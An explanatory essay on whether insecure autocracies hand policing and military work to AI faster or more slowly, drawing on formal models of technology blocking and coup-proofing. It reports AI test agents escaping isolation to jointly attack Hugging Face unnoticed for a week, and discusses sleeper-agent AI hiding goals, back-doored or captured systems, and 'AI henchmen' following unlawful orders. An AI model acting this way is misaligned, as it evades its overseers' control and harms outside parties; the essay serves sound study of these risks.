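# Whether insecure autocracies hand security work to AI faster or more slowly

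## Regime insecurity, delegation and types of autocracy

An autocracy is a state in which elections cannot remove the people who govern. Its rulers rely on police, intelligence services and armies to watch, identify, detain and punish people, and to use force if needed. Software now does parts of this coercive work: it matches faces to watch lists, ranks suspects and steers some weapons to their targets. Rulers differ in regime insecurity, which is how likely they think they are to lose power, whether through mass protest, a coup or a foreign attack. There are good reasons to expect that insecurity makes autocracies hand security work to artificial intelligence (AI) faster, and also good reasons to expect the opposite.

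Coercion has always needed people, which gives insecure autocracies a reason to hand security work to AI faster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, points out that even totalitarian states have to staff their security apparatus with humans, who can refuse orders, overthrow the government, or stand aside while others do. AI systems form no power base of their own and do not defy authority out of conviction, so they should appeal strongly to a ruler who worries about his officers. Foreign rivalry is another reason to move faster, because a state that keeps humans in jobs its rivals have automated may fall behind.

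A qualification in the same paper supports the view that insecure autocracies will hand over security work more slowly. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI systems behave this way "if successfully controlled", which is hard to guarantee. Whoever builds, updates and runs the system gains a hold over the security services, and the system may also fail unexpectedly. A secure ruler can survive a disaster at a police command centre and repair the damage, but a ruler who could be driven into exile by a single mutiny may not get the chance. On this view, the most insecure rulers should keep human chains of command the longest, despite their flaws, because they at least know how those fail.

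### Threats from the street, the palace and abroad

Which of these expectations holds may depend on whom the ruler fears. Mass threat comes from popular unrest, as in 1989, when the Chinese leadership sent the army against protesters occupying Tiananmen Square. Elite threat comes from insiders such as officers and rivals. For example, *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study of succession in the Chinese Communist Party, says that Mao Zedong's second-in-command, Lin Biao, or his family attempted a coup. Foreign threat comes from other states. Iran's rulers faced it in a 2026 war in which the US military struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

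A ruler can be safe from one of these threats and badly exposed to another, partly because the remedies conflict. The army that suppressed the protests of 1989 was also the body best able to remove a leader by force. Not long afterwards, according to Ajirotutu and colleagues, President Yang Shangkun and his younger brother, who together had great influence over the military, challenged the new party leader Jiang Zemin, who needed help from the ailing Deng Xiaoping to defeat them. Purging commanders reduces the danger of such challenges but may leave the army less fit to fight, a worry that The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) raises about the latest removals.

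Foreign support also affects how autocrats secure their rule. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* reviews research which found that Soviet sponsorship made it easier for client rulers to protect themselves against coups, and that defence alliances made purges of the elite more likely because the ruler could count on outside troops.

Insecurity is also hard to observe because it is an expectation of losing power. No supreme leader of the Chinese party has permanently lost the position to a challenger since 1949, yet Mao and Deng both behaved as if it might happen, and a series of deputies suffered for it. Researchers therefore have to infer insecurity from visible events, some of which can suggest either more or less of it. As Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain, a failed coup reveals enemies inside the regime and gives the ruler a reason to act, but it also weakens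 the threat from the remaining insiders for a while. The ruler may then be more frightened despite being in less danger.

These differences also apply to technology. A camera network helps a regime against a crowd, but much less against the general whose troops guard the capital, and not at all against a cruise missile.

### How much authority the machine has

"Using AI" covers everything from a search tool to a weapon that fires by itself. Delegation means giving a system authority over a coercive function. It has four levels, and the table gives simple examples of each. A strike package is a plan that matches aircraft and weapons to targets.

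| Level | Policing | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | A camera network matches a face to a watch list and alerts an operator | Software condenses intelligence reports for a planning staff |
| Recommends | A program ranks residents by supposed risk and proposes whom to question | Software orders targets by priority and drafts a strike package |
| Decides unless a human objects | A station gate stays shut for anyone on a watch list until an officer overrides it | A ship's gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles unless the crew holds it back |
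| Acts alone | A roadside camera reads a number plate and issues a fine that no officer reviews | A loitering munition searches an area for radar signals and dives on the source |

The military examples in the first two rows match what Foreign Policy reports the US armed forces did with AI in the Iran war. The systems in the last two rows are older than most people assume. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. But a gun that shoots at anything approaching the ship at missile speed has such a narrow task that a navy can leave it in automatic mode without trusting a machine to judge people.

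The levels can be told apart by what happens when the human does nothing. At the two lower levels, where the system only informs or recommends, no arrest is made and no shot is fired, so an officer who dislikes the order can still stop it by not acting. From the third level up, where the system acts alone or decides unless a human objects, the arrest or shot goes ahead. The argument that AI frees rulers from disobedient officers therefore applies in full only to these higher levels, and most of the systems that researchers have been able to study are at the lower two.

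Informing and recommending still have political effects. A recommendation leaves a record, so a superior can check later who ignored it. Advice also shapes decisions even when a human signs them. The National Defense University's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* argues that AI already changes how commanders exercise authority when it shapes how they read a situation. An official who approves every item on a machine's list has the formal power to refuse but may rarely use it.

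Camera purchases are weak evidence that a government is delegating security decisions to AI. A contract shows that an agency bought equipment, usually equipment that provides information, but not who decides on an arrest. More cameras can easily mean more alerts for human officers to work through, so a government could buy heavily for years without delegating any decisions. Even for a keen buyer, delegation does not follow easily from buying. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) examined the US military when the White House wanted it to adopt AI aggressively. It found a growing role for AI in intelligence analysis and decision support but expected wider diffusion to be harder, above all in physical autonomous systems.

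Some purchases may also be partly for show. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) quotes Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, a China scholar at the University of Zurich, who describes officials who face punishment for both mistakes and inaction, and who respond by documenting everything and chasing rankings. Mittelstaedt was talking about party discipline in general, but a new camera network is highly visible work, so the same incentive seems likely to affect decisions to buy one.

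### One-man rule and party rule

The answer might also depend on the type of autocracy. In a personalist regime, one leader controls appointments, policy and the security services, with little check from a party or an army. Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq are standard examples. In an institutionalized autocracy, a lasting body, most often a ruling party, constrains the leader and regulates careers and succession, as the Institutional Revolutionary Party did in Mexico. A formal party constrains the leader only if its members can act together against a leader who breaks the bargain with them, and the leader knows they can.

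The usual definition comes from the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, in their 2018 book *How Dictatorships Work*. Personalism, in the passage that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda quote, is the extent to which a dictator has "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power". To measure it, Geddes and her co-authors coded eight observable features of each dictatorship for each year. Four concern civilian politics:

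- access to high office depends on personal loyalty to the leader;
- the leader created a new support party after seizing power;
- the leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- that committee is absent or merely rubber-stamps the leader's decisions.

The other four concern the security forces:

- the leader personally controls the security apparatus;
- the leader promotes loyal officers, or those from his own group, or forces others to retire;
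- the leader creates a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or new security force loyal to himself;
- the leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

A two-parameter item response model then turns the eight answers into one score between 0 and 1. Examiners use the same method when some questions are harder than others. In its standard form, the probability that a ruler with underlying personalism θ shows feature *j* is 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(θ − *b*ⱼ))). The "difficulty", *b*ⱼ, is how personalist a ruler has to be before the feature becomes more likely than not, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the feature separates more personalist rulers from less personalist ones. The model estimates θ, which can't be observed directly, from the pattern of answers, so two rulers who each show four features can get different scores.

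Half of the index describes what the ruler has already done to the security forces, and Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that new dictators on average personalize the military more than the civilian side. A high score therefore partly reflects the ruler's past success against threats from elites. If personalist regimes bought either more or less security AI than other regimes, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was one-man rule or the different needs of rulers who already have a loyal guard.

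Personalism is a matter of degree because rulers accumulate power step by step and can stop partway. Geddes's original 1999 classification put each regime in a single category for as long as it lasted. The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that the categories "party", "military" and "personalist" measure different aspects of politics, which makes it hard to say when a regime has moved from one to another. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* therefore treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as three dimensions that each vary over time, so a regime can be high on two of them at once.

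Researchers still use yes-or-no classifications because they are convenient. In *The Personalist Penalty*, a study of economic growth, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) split autocracies into personalist and institutionalized so that their estimates can be compared with earlier work. They concede that a sharp threshold misses gradual change and that the right threshold probably differs between measures.

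China under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012, is a borderline case of personalist dictatorship. In March 2018, when the party removed the limit on presidential terms, Frantz and Wright assessed Xi against the index with the intelligence analyst Andrea Kendall-Taylor, in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China’s strongman?*. Loyalty to Xi governed access to high office, and he largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus. But he had no paramilitary force of his own like Vladimir Putin's National Guard, and he had risen through an old party with its own system of promotion. They concluded that he had not yet crossed into personalist dictatorship. A month later, the essay *China in Xi’s “New Era”*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, said that personalistic rule had returned. The essay was describing the direction of change rather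 than whether Xi had crossed a threshold, so the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

Later work has not settled the matter. Blattman and colleagues name both Xi and Putin as rulers who have systematically removed institutional checks, but note that Russia's autocracy was never as institutionalized as China's. In *Burying Deng*, Czin (2025) describes Xi as having bent or broken the norms of the post-Mao era one by one, yet having renovated the party's system of control rather than replaced it. Ajirotutu and colleagues see personalist dictatorship returning to prominence, but they also describe party officials who resist indirectly by complying on the surface and doing little.

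Outsiders can't easily tell from the party's meetings how much power Xi holds over it. In October 2026 the Central Committee endorsed the expulsion of 33 people from the party and set the next congress for the second half of 2027, when observers widely expect Xi to secure a fourth term. Loo reports an estimate that about a fifth of the committee's full members have now gone. Either a committee with real power over its leader or a rubber stamp could hold such a meeting, though they would receive different scores on the index. The data that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda analyse end in 2010, so they contain no score for Xi. The safest description is a heavily personalized party-based regime, though the extent of personalization is disputed.

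### What a ruler would be risking

A ruler who delegates coercion runs several risks that are easy to confuse. The most obvious is error, such as when police detain the wrong man because of a mistaken face match. The victim suffers most of the harm, and a ruler may tolerate many such errors, at least until one harms a general's son or starts a riot.

A captured system still works, but for someone other than the ruler. A security chief could quietly take his friends off the watch list and add the ruler's. A foreign supplier could build in a back door for itself. Rulers have long faced the risk of disloyal guards, but now one person with the right password might turn a whole network against them at once.

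Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of those who deployed it, in ways they cannot promptly stop or correct. It can happen without anyone plotting it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry led by the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

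This was a company test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its public products, and the agents were trying to pass an exam. That is quite different from a police network acting against its ministry. The delay is still relevant, because the specialists in charge found out late even though they had built the system and had its logs.

An autocrat might find out even later that a system has stopped obeying. Blattman and colleagues discuss the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates who fear reprisal withhold information that the ruler needs to survive. They suggest that the problem gets worse when one person decides alone, surrounded by people chosen for loyalty over competence. The personalist ruler, who is freest to delegate, may therefore also be the last to find out. How much this delay matters depends on the level of delegation. If a system only informs, officers can ignore it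 once they notice something is wrong, but a system that acts alone may already have done the damage by then.

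## What formal models predict about threatened rulers and risky technology

A ruler who considers handing a security task to AI must weigh the chance that the system ruins him against the chance that he falls without it. An illustrative calculation, not a published result, shows how insecurity could change his decision.

Suppose that over some period a ruler stays in power with probability *s* if he relies on people alone, and with probability *s′* if he delegates to AI and the AI works. Delegating also brings an independent chance *q* of an AI disaster that ends his rule. His probability of survival if he delegates is then *s′*(1 − *q*), which is higher than *s* when *q* is below 1 − *s*/*s′*.

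For a ruler with an even chance of survival (*s* = 0.5), which a working system would raise to 0.8, that limit is a 37.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. For a secure ruler whose chance of survival would rise from 0.95 to 0.98, it is about 3 per cent. The AI removes 60 per cent of the danger in both cases, so the limits differ only because the first ruler was in more danger to begin with. If the system also removed 60 per cent of the danger for a desperate ruler with *s* = 0.1, he should accept a risk of up to 84 per cent.

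This argument for expecting insecure autocrats to move first assumes that both rulers face the same *q*, but insecurity may itself make disaster more likely. A frightened ruler deploys in a hurry, may have purged the people who understood the system, and has more enemies trying to capture it. If *q* rises to 0.45 for the ruler with even odds, delegating lowers his chances from 0.5 to 0.44 (0.8 × 0.55), so he now refuses. If the secure ruler's engineers keep *q* down to 0.02, delegating raises his chances slightly, from 0.95 to 0.96 (0.98 × 0.98), so he delegates.

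So it matters whether insecurity raises a ruler's tolerance for disaster faster than it raises the likelihood of disaster, and arithmetic can't settle that. It does suggest that the disagreement matters most when the system can act without an officer, because only then do the two effects of insecurity strongly oppose each other. Officers can ignore a system that only informs them, so its *q* is small and even a secure ruler may find the risk acceptable.

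### Rulers who block useful technology

Economists have studied a similar choice in the history of industrialization. In the nineteenth century the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories that would have made their countries richer and given the rulers more to tax. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that Austria-Hungary came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) presents a formal model of this behaviour, a simplified world in which each actor has stated aims and their best choices are worked out mathematically. Its central idea, the political replacement effect, is that a ruler may reject a useful technology because adopting it makes his removal more likely.

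The model has a ruler, a population and a supply of possible successors. In each period the ruler decides whether to adopt a new technology. Chance then fixes how costly it would be to replace him, the citizens keep or replace him, and whoever holds power collects taxes. The ruler's decision depends on three numbers:

- α is the gain from the technology: adoption multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1.
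- µ is the incumbency advantage: the average cost of replacing a ruler who has adopted, as a share of output.
- γ measures how far adoption erodes that advantage: the average cost of replacing a ruler who has *not* adopted is γµ. If γ = 1, adoption erodes nothing.

The actual cost of replacement can fall anywhere within one half of its average, with equal likelihood. Citizens remove a ruler who has adopted only if the cost turns out to be negative, that is, if the country would do better without him. He therefore survives with probability ½ + µ. A ruler who refuses faces a harder test, because any successor would adopt at once and the citizens would gain α − 1 by the change. They keep him only if replacing him would cost at least that much, so he survives with probability ½ + γµ − (α − 1). Adoption also makes holding office worth α times as much. The ruler adopts if

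α*P*[½ + µ] ≥ *P*[½ + γµ − (α − 1)],

where *P* confines each value to between 0 and 1, since these are probabilities.

In a worked example, the technology raises output by 5 per cent (α = 1.05), and a ruler who refuses it has three times the incumbency advantage of one who adopts it (γ = 3).

| Incumbency advantage µ | Survival if he adopts | Value of adopting (1.05 × survival) | Survival if he refuses, and value of refusing | Choice |
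|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.45 | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 | Blocks |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.735 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.945 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The ruler blocks the technology when his advantage, µ, is between about 0.04 and 0.45. Below 0.04 he adopts it because he has almost no advantage to lose and the citizens are likely to remove him if he withholds something useful. Above 0.45 he is so entrenched that adoption hardly threatens him, so he adopts it for the extra revenue. At µ = 0.2, he faces no risk of removal if he blocks the technology, while adopting it would give him 5 per cent more output to tax but a 30 per cent chance of being removed.

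The blocking range depends heavily on how much the technology raises output. With γ still at 3, the range disappears once α passes about 1.3. A ruler may forgo a small improvement to protect his position, but in this model he would not forgo one that raised output by a third.

Acemoglu and Robinson offer several reasons why adopting new technology might erode a ruler's position. New industries enrich his rivals. He also rose to power because he was good at surviving under existing conditions, and he may be worse at it once they change. The reason closest to policing concerns troop placement. A ruler who knows which two of ten regions are dangerous can concentrate his whole army there. After an upheaval, he no longer knows where trouble will start and has to spread the same army over all ten.

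Acemoglu and Robinson's 2002 working paper gives the fuller version of the model, including two extensions that bear on autocracies. One adds an income that the ruler draws from office regardless of technology, such as rents from land. The larger this income, the more he blocks new technology, because a little extra tax revenue can't make up for losing it. If it is much larger than his tax revenue, he compares only his chances of staying in power with and without the technology, and the blocking range in the example widens to between 0.025 and 0.5. Institutions that limit what a ruler can extract therefore make him less inclined to block.

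The other extension adds a foreign enemy, which is more likely to invade successfully if the country is technologically behind. Suppose a ruler who refuses the technology has only a 50 per cent chance of escaping invasion. Adopting a technology with α = 1.05 raises this to 52.5 per cent. The ruler then gains both revenue and safety from invasion, and the blocking range shrinks to between about 0.053 and 0.407. The change is modest because the technology is only 5 per cent better. The effect could be much larger if a rival's weapons made defeat almost certain for a ruler who refused, which is how advocates of automating nuclear retaliation see the situation.

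The historical evidence is only suggestive. Acemoglu and Robinson place Britain and, later, Germany among the countries whose landed elites were too entrenched to fear industry. In their account, the United States had too much political competition for anyone to block it, and Russia and Austria-Hungary were in between. They call this an interpretation, and it fits a handful of cases whose outcomes they already knew. The model also allows two explanations for why Russia's government changed its mind about industry after losing the Crimean War. The defeat showed the danger from abroad and weakened the monarchy at home, and either effect could have ended the blocking.

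### How much of this carries over to AI

Acemoglu and Robinson's model concerns technology that makes a country more productive. It assumes that γ is at least 1, so adoption never strengthens the ruler's hold on power, but adopting surveillance technology may. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2021) model a government that represses opponents before they can organize, with technology that helps both sides. They find that technological progress may strengthen authoritarian control. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this corresponds to a γ below 1, and the adoption condition then holds for every ruler. With γ = 0.5 and µ = 0.2, for instance, the ruler survives with probability 0.70 if he adopts and 0.55 if he refuses. The example about troops also suggests that surveillance differs from industrialization, which left a ruler unsure where the next uprising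 would come from, because a good surveillance network would let him find out.

Surveillance can also backfire. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes false alarms that anger innocent people and overwhelm the security services, and missed threats that leave a regime feeling safer than it is. Enough of either error could push γ back above 1. A system of doubtful loyalty could do the same, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI agents, which no court can jail, have no loyalty in the human sense.

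Therefore, γ probably varies with the level of delegation. It could be well below 1 for a camera network that informs the police and well above 1 for an armed system that acts alone. A ruler might eagerly buy the cameras and refuse the weapons without any change in how insecure he feels.

A more serious difficulty concerns the least secure rulers, at the top of the table. They adopt because citizens share in the gains from industry and punish a ruler who holds it back. Citizens have no similar reason to punish a ruler whose police lack face recognition. If the technology benefits neither the citizens nor the treasury, α is effectively 1, and the condition shrinks to *P*[½ + µ] ≥ *P*[½ + γµ]. Any ruler with some advantage to gain or lose then adopts if γ is below 1 and blocks if γ is above 1, however secure he is, so the pattern of adopting at both ends and blocking in the middle disappears.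 Insecurity can still matter, but only by changing γ, for example because a purged ministry runs the system badly. The model therefore lends little support to the idea that the most insecure autocrats will automate coercion first, even though the top row of the table seems to show that.

Acemoglu and Robinson's example of a low µ is the nineteenth-century United States, where institutions constrained weak elites and many people took part in politics. An autocrat who expects a coup within the year is insecure in a different way, so the top row doesn't describe a shaky dictatorship.

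The model also doesn't show which autocrats would gain most from a tool that strengthens them. A γ of 0.5 doubles the ruler's existing advantage, so a ruler with no advantage gains nothing. The survival calculation at the start of this section assumed instead that AI removes the same share of danger for every ruler, which helps the weakest most. Each assumption is plausible for some systems. A list of suspects is little use to a ruler whose police won't make the arrests, so tools that provide information may help rulers more if they already control their police. A system that could make up for missing or disobedient police would do more for weak rulers, but it would need far more authority.

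Gomes's *AI-tocracy dynamics* models a regime that pursues political control by investing in digital surveillance rather than industry. Both the degree of authoritarianism and the efficacy of the surveillance can vary. This is closer to what governments actually buy, but the model still covers watching people, not letting machines decide what to do about them.

Acemoglu and Robinson also treat the regime as one actor, which matters when comparing one-man rule with party rule. A surveillance system that reports to the leader's private office may have a γ below 1 for him and above 1 for everyone else on the party's executive committee, since he can use it on them. The others may be able to block it or insist on sharing control in an institutionalized autocracy, but not in a personalist regime, where the leader can buy whatever strengthens him. But a personalist leader also tends to have more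 to lose from falling, because there are fewer limits on what he can extract from office, so by the logic of the first extension he should be warier of anything with a γ above 1. If this is right, personalist rulers should be more eager than other autocrats to buy tools they control, and more opposed to tools they don't. This is an inference from the model, which doesn't include parties or committees.

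Some other assumptions fit AI badly. The ruler in the model knows γ before he chooses, but an autocrat buying an AI system may learn how reliable it is only in a crisis. The model's ruler also adopts completely or not at all, whereas real rulers can choose a system that only recommends actions. Finally, a new ruler in the model always adopts, because he has no advantage to protect in the period when he takes power. For AI, this would mean a burst of adoption after each change of leader, which researchers could check. That burst seems less likely where the new leader inherits a system that his predecessor's security chief built.

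### The guardianship dilemma

For this question, the most important thing Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out is the army. They note that replacement could happen through a coup, but no general in the model decides whether to launch one. Yet officers have been the main danger to dictators. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites research by Svolik which found that coups caused more than two-thirds of extraconstitutional leadership changes in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

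The old dilemma in their title is that any force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. The traditional version predicts that as outside threats grow, the ruler must either strengthen the army, which makes a coup more likely, or keep it weak and leave himself open to the enemy.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that this reasoning overlooks the enemy that new rulers still have to fight after a coup. A general considering a coup therefore has to expect both to seize power and to defeat that enemy. In Mali in 2012, officers overthrew the president during a Tuareg rebellion and then had to deal with the rebellion themselves.

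Their model makes this precise. The ruler chooses a general and gives him an army of fighting strength *F*. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup against the ruler's own guard, which has strength 1. Whoever is left in charge of the army then faces an outside threat of strength *T*, which can be a foreign army or a domestic opponent outside the government. In every fight, the chance of winning is one's own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. Supreme power is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth *b*, and losing to either opponent is worth 0. A coup also costs him *c* to attempt. His two options are therefore worth:

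- coup: *F*/(*F* + 1) × *F*/(*F* + *T*) − *c*
- loyalty: *b* × *F*/(*F* + *T*)

McMahon and Slantchev use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30 in their charts. With those values and an army of strength 4, a general facing an external threat of strength 1 expects 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 from a coup and only 0.20 from loyalty, so he attempts a coup. Against a threat of strength 4, a coup is worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal. Loyalty becomes the better choice once the threat exceeds about 3.3.

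If everyone knows how serious the threat is, the ruler can always avoid a coup. He can arm the general fully when the threat is grave, but when it is milder he holds back enough resources to keep the general loyal, even if this leaves the army weaker than the threat warrants. McMahon and Slantchev see the first pattern in Saddam Hussein, who relaxed his controls on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran. They see the second in Muammar Qaddafi, who faced only moderate threats for most of his rule in Libya and kept his army weak.

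Coups happen in the model when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who is fairly sure that the danger is great will give the general a large army, and if the danger turns out to be small, the general uses the army against him. A ruler who expects a small threat provides a small army, which stays loyal but can't cope if the threat turns out to be large. Unlike the traditional account, the model predicts that disagreement about outside threats can cause coups, while growth in those threats need not. McMahon and Slantchev point out that this fits studies which find fewer coups during wars and crises, when the danger is plain to everyone. They admit that other explanations also fit those findings and that disagreement is hard to measure directly.

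Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) changes McMahon and Slantchev's assumption that an officer gets nothing if the outsiders win, and finds a worse result for the ruler. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers can also be disloyal by staying in barracks and letting the crowd or the rebels remove the ruler. Egypt's army did not save Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and kept its institutional power after he fell.

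The ruler in Paine's model chooses between a competent army and a personalist one, whose officers depend on him and would do badly under anyone else. His best choice as outside threats grow depends on how the competent officers would fare after a transition, and Paine works through the cases in *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*. If they would fare well, he keeps the personalist army however strong the threat becomes, because a competent one would probably abandon him. If they would fare badly, he starts with a personalist army and switches to a competent one once the threat is strong enough. In that case, the risk of a coup falls as the threat grows, jumps at the switch, and then falls again. In an intermediate case he also switches, but when the threat grows stronger still, disloyal officers would rather stand aside than launch a coup.

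A ruler is therefore better off with a competent army only when a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime, including the officers, because otherwise the army has too little reason to fight for him. Paine's earlier paper, *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, makes a similar distinction. Strong revolutionary threats push the ruler towards a professional army and make a coup more likely, while other threats leave him better off with a personalist army.

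Paine disagrees with McMahon and Slantchev less than their predictions suggest. McMahon and Slantchev assume that officers have everything to lose, which is roughly the case when a foreign invader would disband the army. Officers are in the position Paine assumes when they face a crowd that wants new elections and has no quarrel with the army. Which of these threats is growing therefore matters a great deal to a ruler.

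Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion suffer less from the dilemma. Their leaders had to give commanders real authority to win the war, and after years of fighting together, each side can believe the other's promises to share power. The Chinese Communist Party took power this way in 1949. But the commanders who fought that war are dead, and trust based on shared experience should weaken as officers who made their careers in peacetime replace them.

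None of these guardianship models includes AI, but they suggest that it matters who controls it. In the earlier example, a general with an army of strength 4 stays loyal against a threat of 4. If AI for planning and targeting raises his army's strength to 6 and nothing else changes, a coup becomes worth about 0.21 to him and loyalty 0.15, so he attempts one. The ruler's own guard would have to double in strength to keep the general loyal. On this reasoning, a ruler who fears his officers should give AI to his guard and secret police before the regular army, even where the army needs it more. He should hesitate less to give it to the army when a foreign threat is grave and obvious.

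AI that only provides information could also affect the dilemma, since coups in McMahon and Slantchev's model happen because the ruler knows less about the threat than his generals do. A system that let him assess the threat independently would narrow that gap, but the gap could widen if the army ran the system and decided what he saw.

Paine's argument, which is more directly relevant to delegation, is that officers are most likely to refuse orders when the opposition is moderate and they could expect to keep their careers under it. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken the check that such refusals place on rulers. A ruler who faces a moderate opposition and has a professional army therefore has a strong reason to want machines that would carry out orders soldiers would refuse, while one who has already filled his army with people who depend on him has less need of such machines.

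## Whether rulers who distrust their officers will trust machines

Autocrats distrust the people they rule and often the soldiers who protect them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that this distrust could lead them to embrace AI. He begins with coup-proofing, which means promoting officers and choosing strategies so that nobody inside the regime can build a rival centre of power, even if this makes the army fight worse. A ruler who does this would like to need fewer soldiers, because he can rely only on those from the most loyal parts of the population. Democracies such as the United States, Britain and Israel also have high-technology armed forces, but they regularly describe their trained professionals as the key to their success.

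Horowitz then considers a fighter squadron. A ruler has to put pilots into armed aircraft that they could turn against him. If the aircraft flew by remote control or with the help of AI, a few loyalists could run a larger force from a command post that the regime controls. Autocrats may hesitate at first to give machines control over force that they want to keep for themselves. But all else being equal, their distrust of people could overcome that reluctance. The argument takes up a few paragraphs of an article on nuclear stability and rests on reasoning about incentives, because evidence on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems is still scarce.

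In the squadron example, the ruler could replace the pilots with loyalists who fly the aircraft by remote control and still make every decision. Letting the aircraft make decisions becomes attractive when he has too few loyalists. Suppose he trusts 200 operators. If each flies one aircraft, he has a force of 200. If the aircraft choose their own targets and operators can only object, each operator might supervise 20, giving him a force of 4,000. On this reasoning, the rulers who trust the fewest people have the most to gain from letting machines decide.

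Concentrating control also makes a single betrayal more damaging. Suppose that each of 1,000 pilots has an independent 2 per cent chance of joining a coup. About 20 would join, and the ruler would run almost no risk of losing a tenth of his force. If ten equally unreliable operators control 100 aircraft each, the expected loss is still 2 per cent of the force, but the chance that at least a tenth of it turns on him rises to 18 per cent. To bring that chance down to 2 per cent, he has to find operators who are a tenth as likely to join a coup, which he may manage, since he can know ten people personally. Real officers also tend to join a coup when they expect others to, so the force with 1,000 pilots is less safe than this calculation implies.

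### Replacing the people a ruler needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that could replace the loyalists too. It points out that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and that this dependence spreads power through society. AI that surpassed top human experts and robots that could fully replace soldiers would remove that dependence. A head of state could push for military systems that put his orders above the law. Strikes would lose much of their effect, and he could eventually replace even his allies. Allies who foresee this have a reason to object while he still needs them.

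Davidson and colleagues describe a danger but don't estimate how likely autocrats are to bring it about. Their scenario requires AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and a government and army that have already deployed it. It also requires machines that can do a soldier's physical work, where the Carnegie Endowment expected military adoption to be hardest. Even if only the ministries had loyal AI, it would help a ruler with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents.

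In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) explains why rulers would be tempted to replace officers with machines. Dictators usually respond to the guardianship dilemma by choosing loyal mediocrities, and end up with a state that handles crises badly. A capable machine without ambitions would free them from choosing between competence and loyalty. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters aren't real people, and that such presenters need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

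Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both are statements of intent, and both concern government administration, where a failed experiment is much less likely to lead to a mutiny than one in the presidential guard.

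Machines might also obey orders that people would refuse. According to *Law-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents to obey human laws, AI agents that work for a government and aren't designed this way may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders. The article calls them "AI henchmen". Their obedience depends on their designers, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules that stop AI systems from assisting with coups. If an autocrat rented a model from a company that took this advice, the model could refuse some of his orders. But he can change the law, so even a law-abiding system might do most of what he wants.

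### Why machines may be no safer than officers

Rulers control their officers with threats and rewards. The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that neither works on an autonomous AI agent. Interrogators can't frighten it into confessing, and it can quickly multiply or move elsewhere. It can only simulate the honour and willingness to sacrifice that strong states ask of their servants. Veitch concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term.

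Rulers have to threaten officers because officers have interests of their own, which a missile does not. If a ruler can inspect an AI system, retrain it and switch it off, it may not matter that it doesn't fear him. He can also put it through thousands of simulated coups before he deploys it, which he can't do with a general. But tests can mislead. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Fear of punishment may still restrain a general who has fooled every loyalty test, but it would not restrain a machine.

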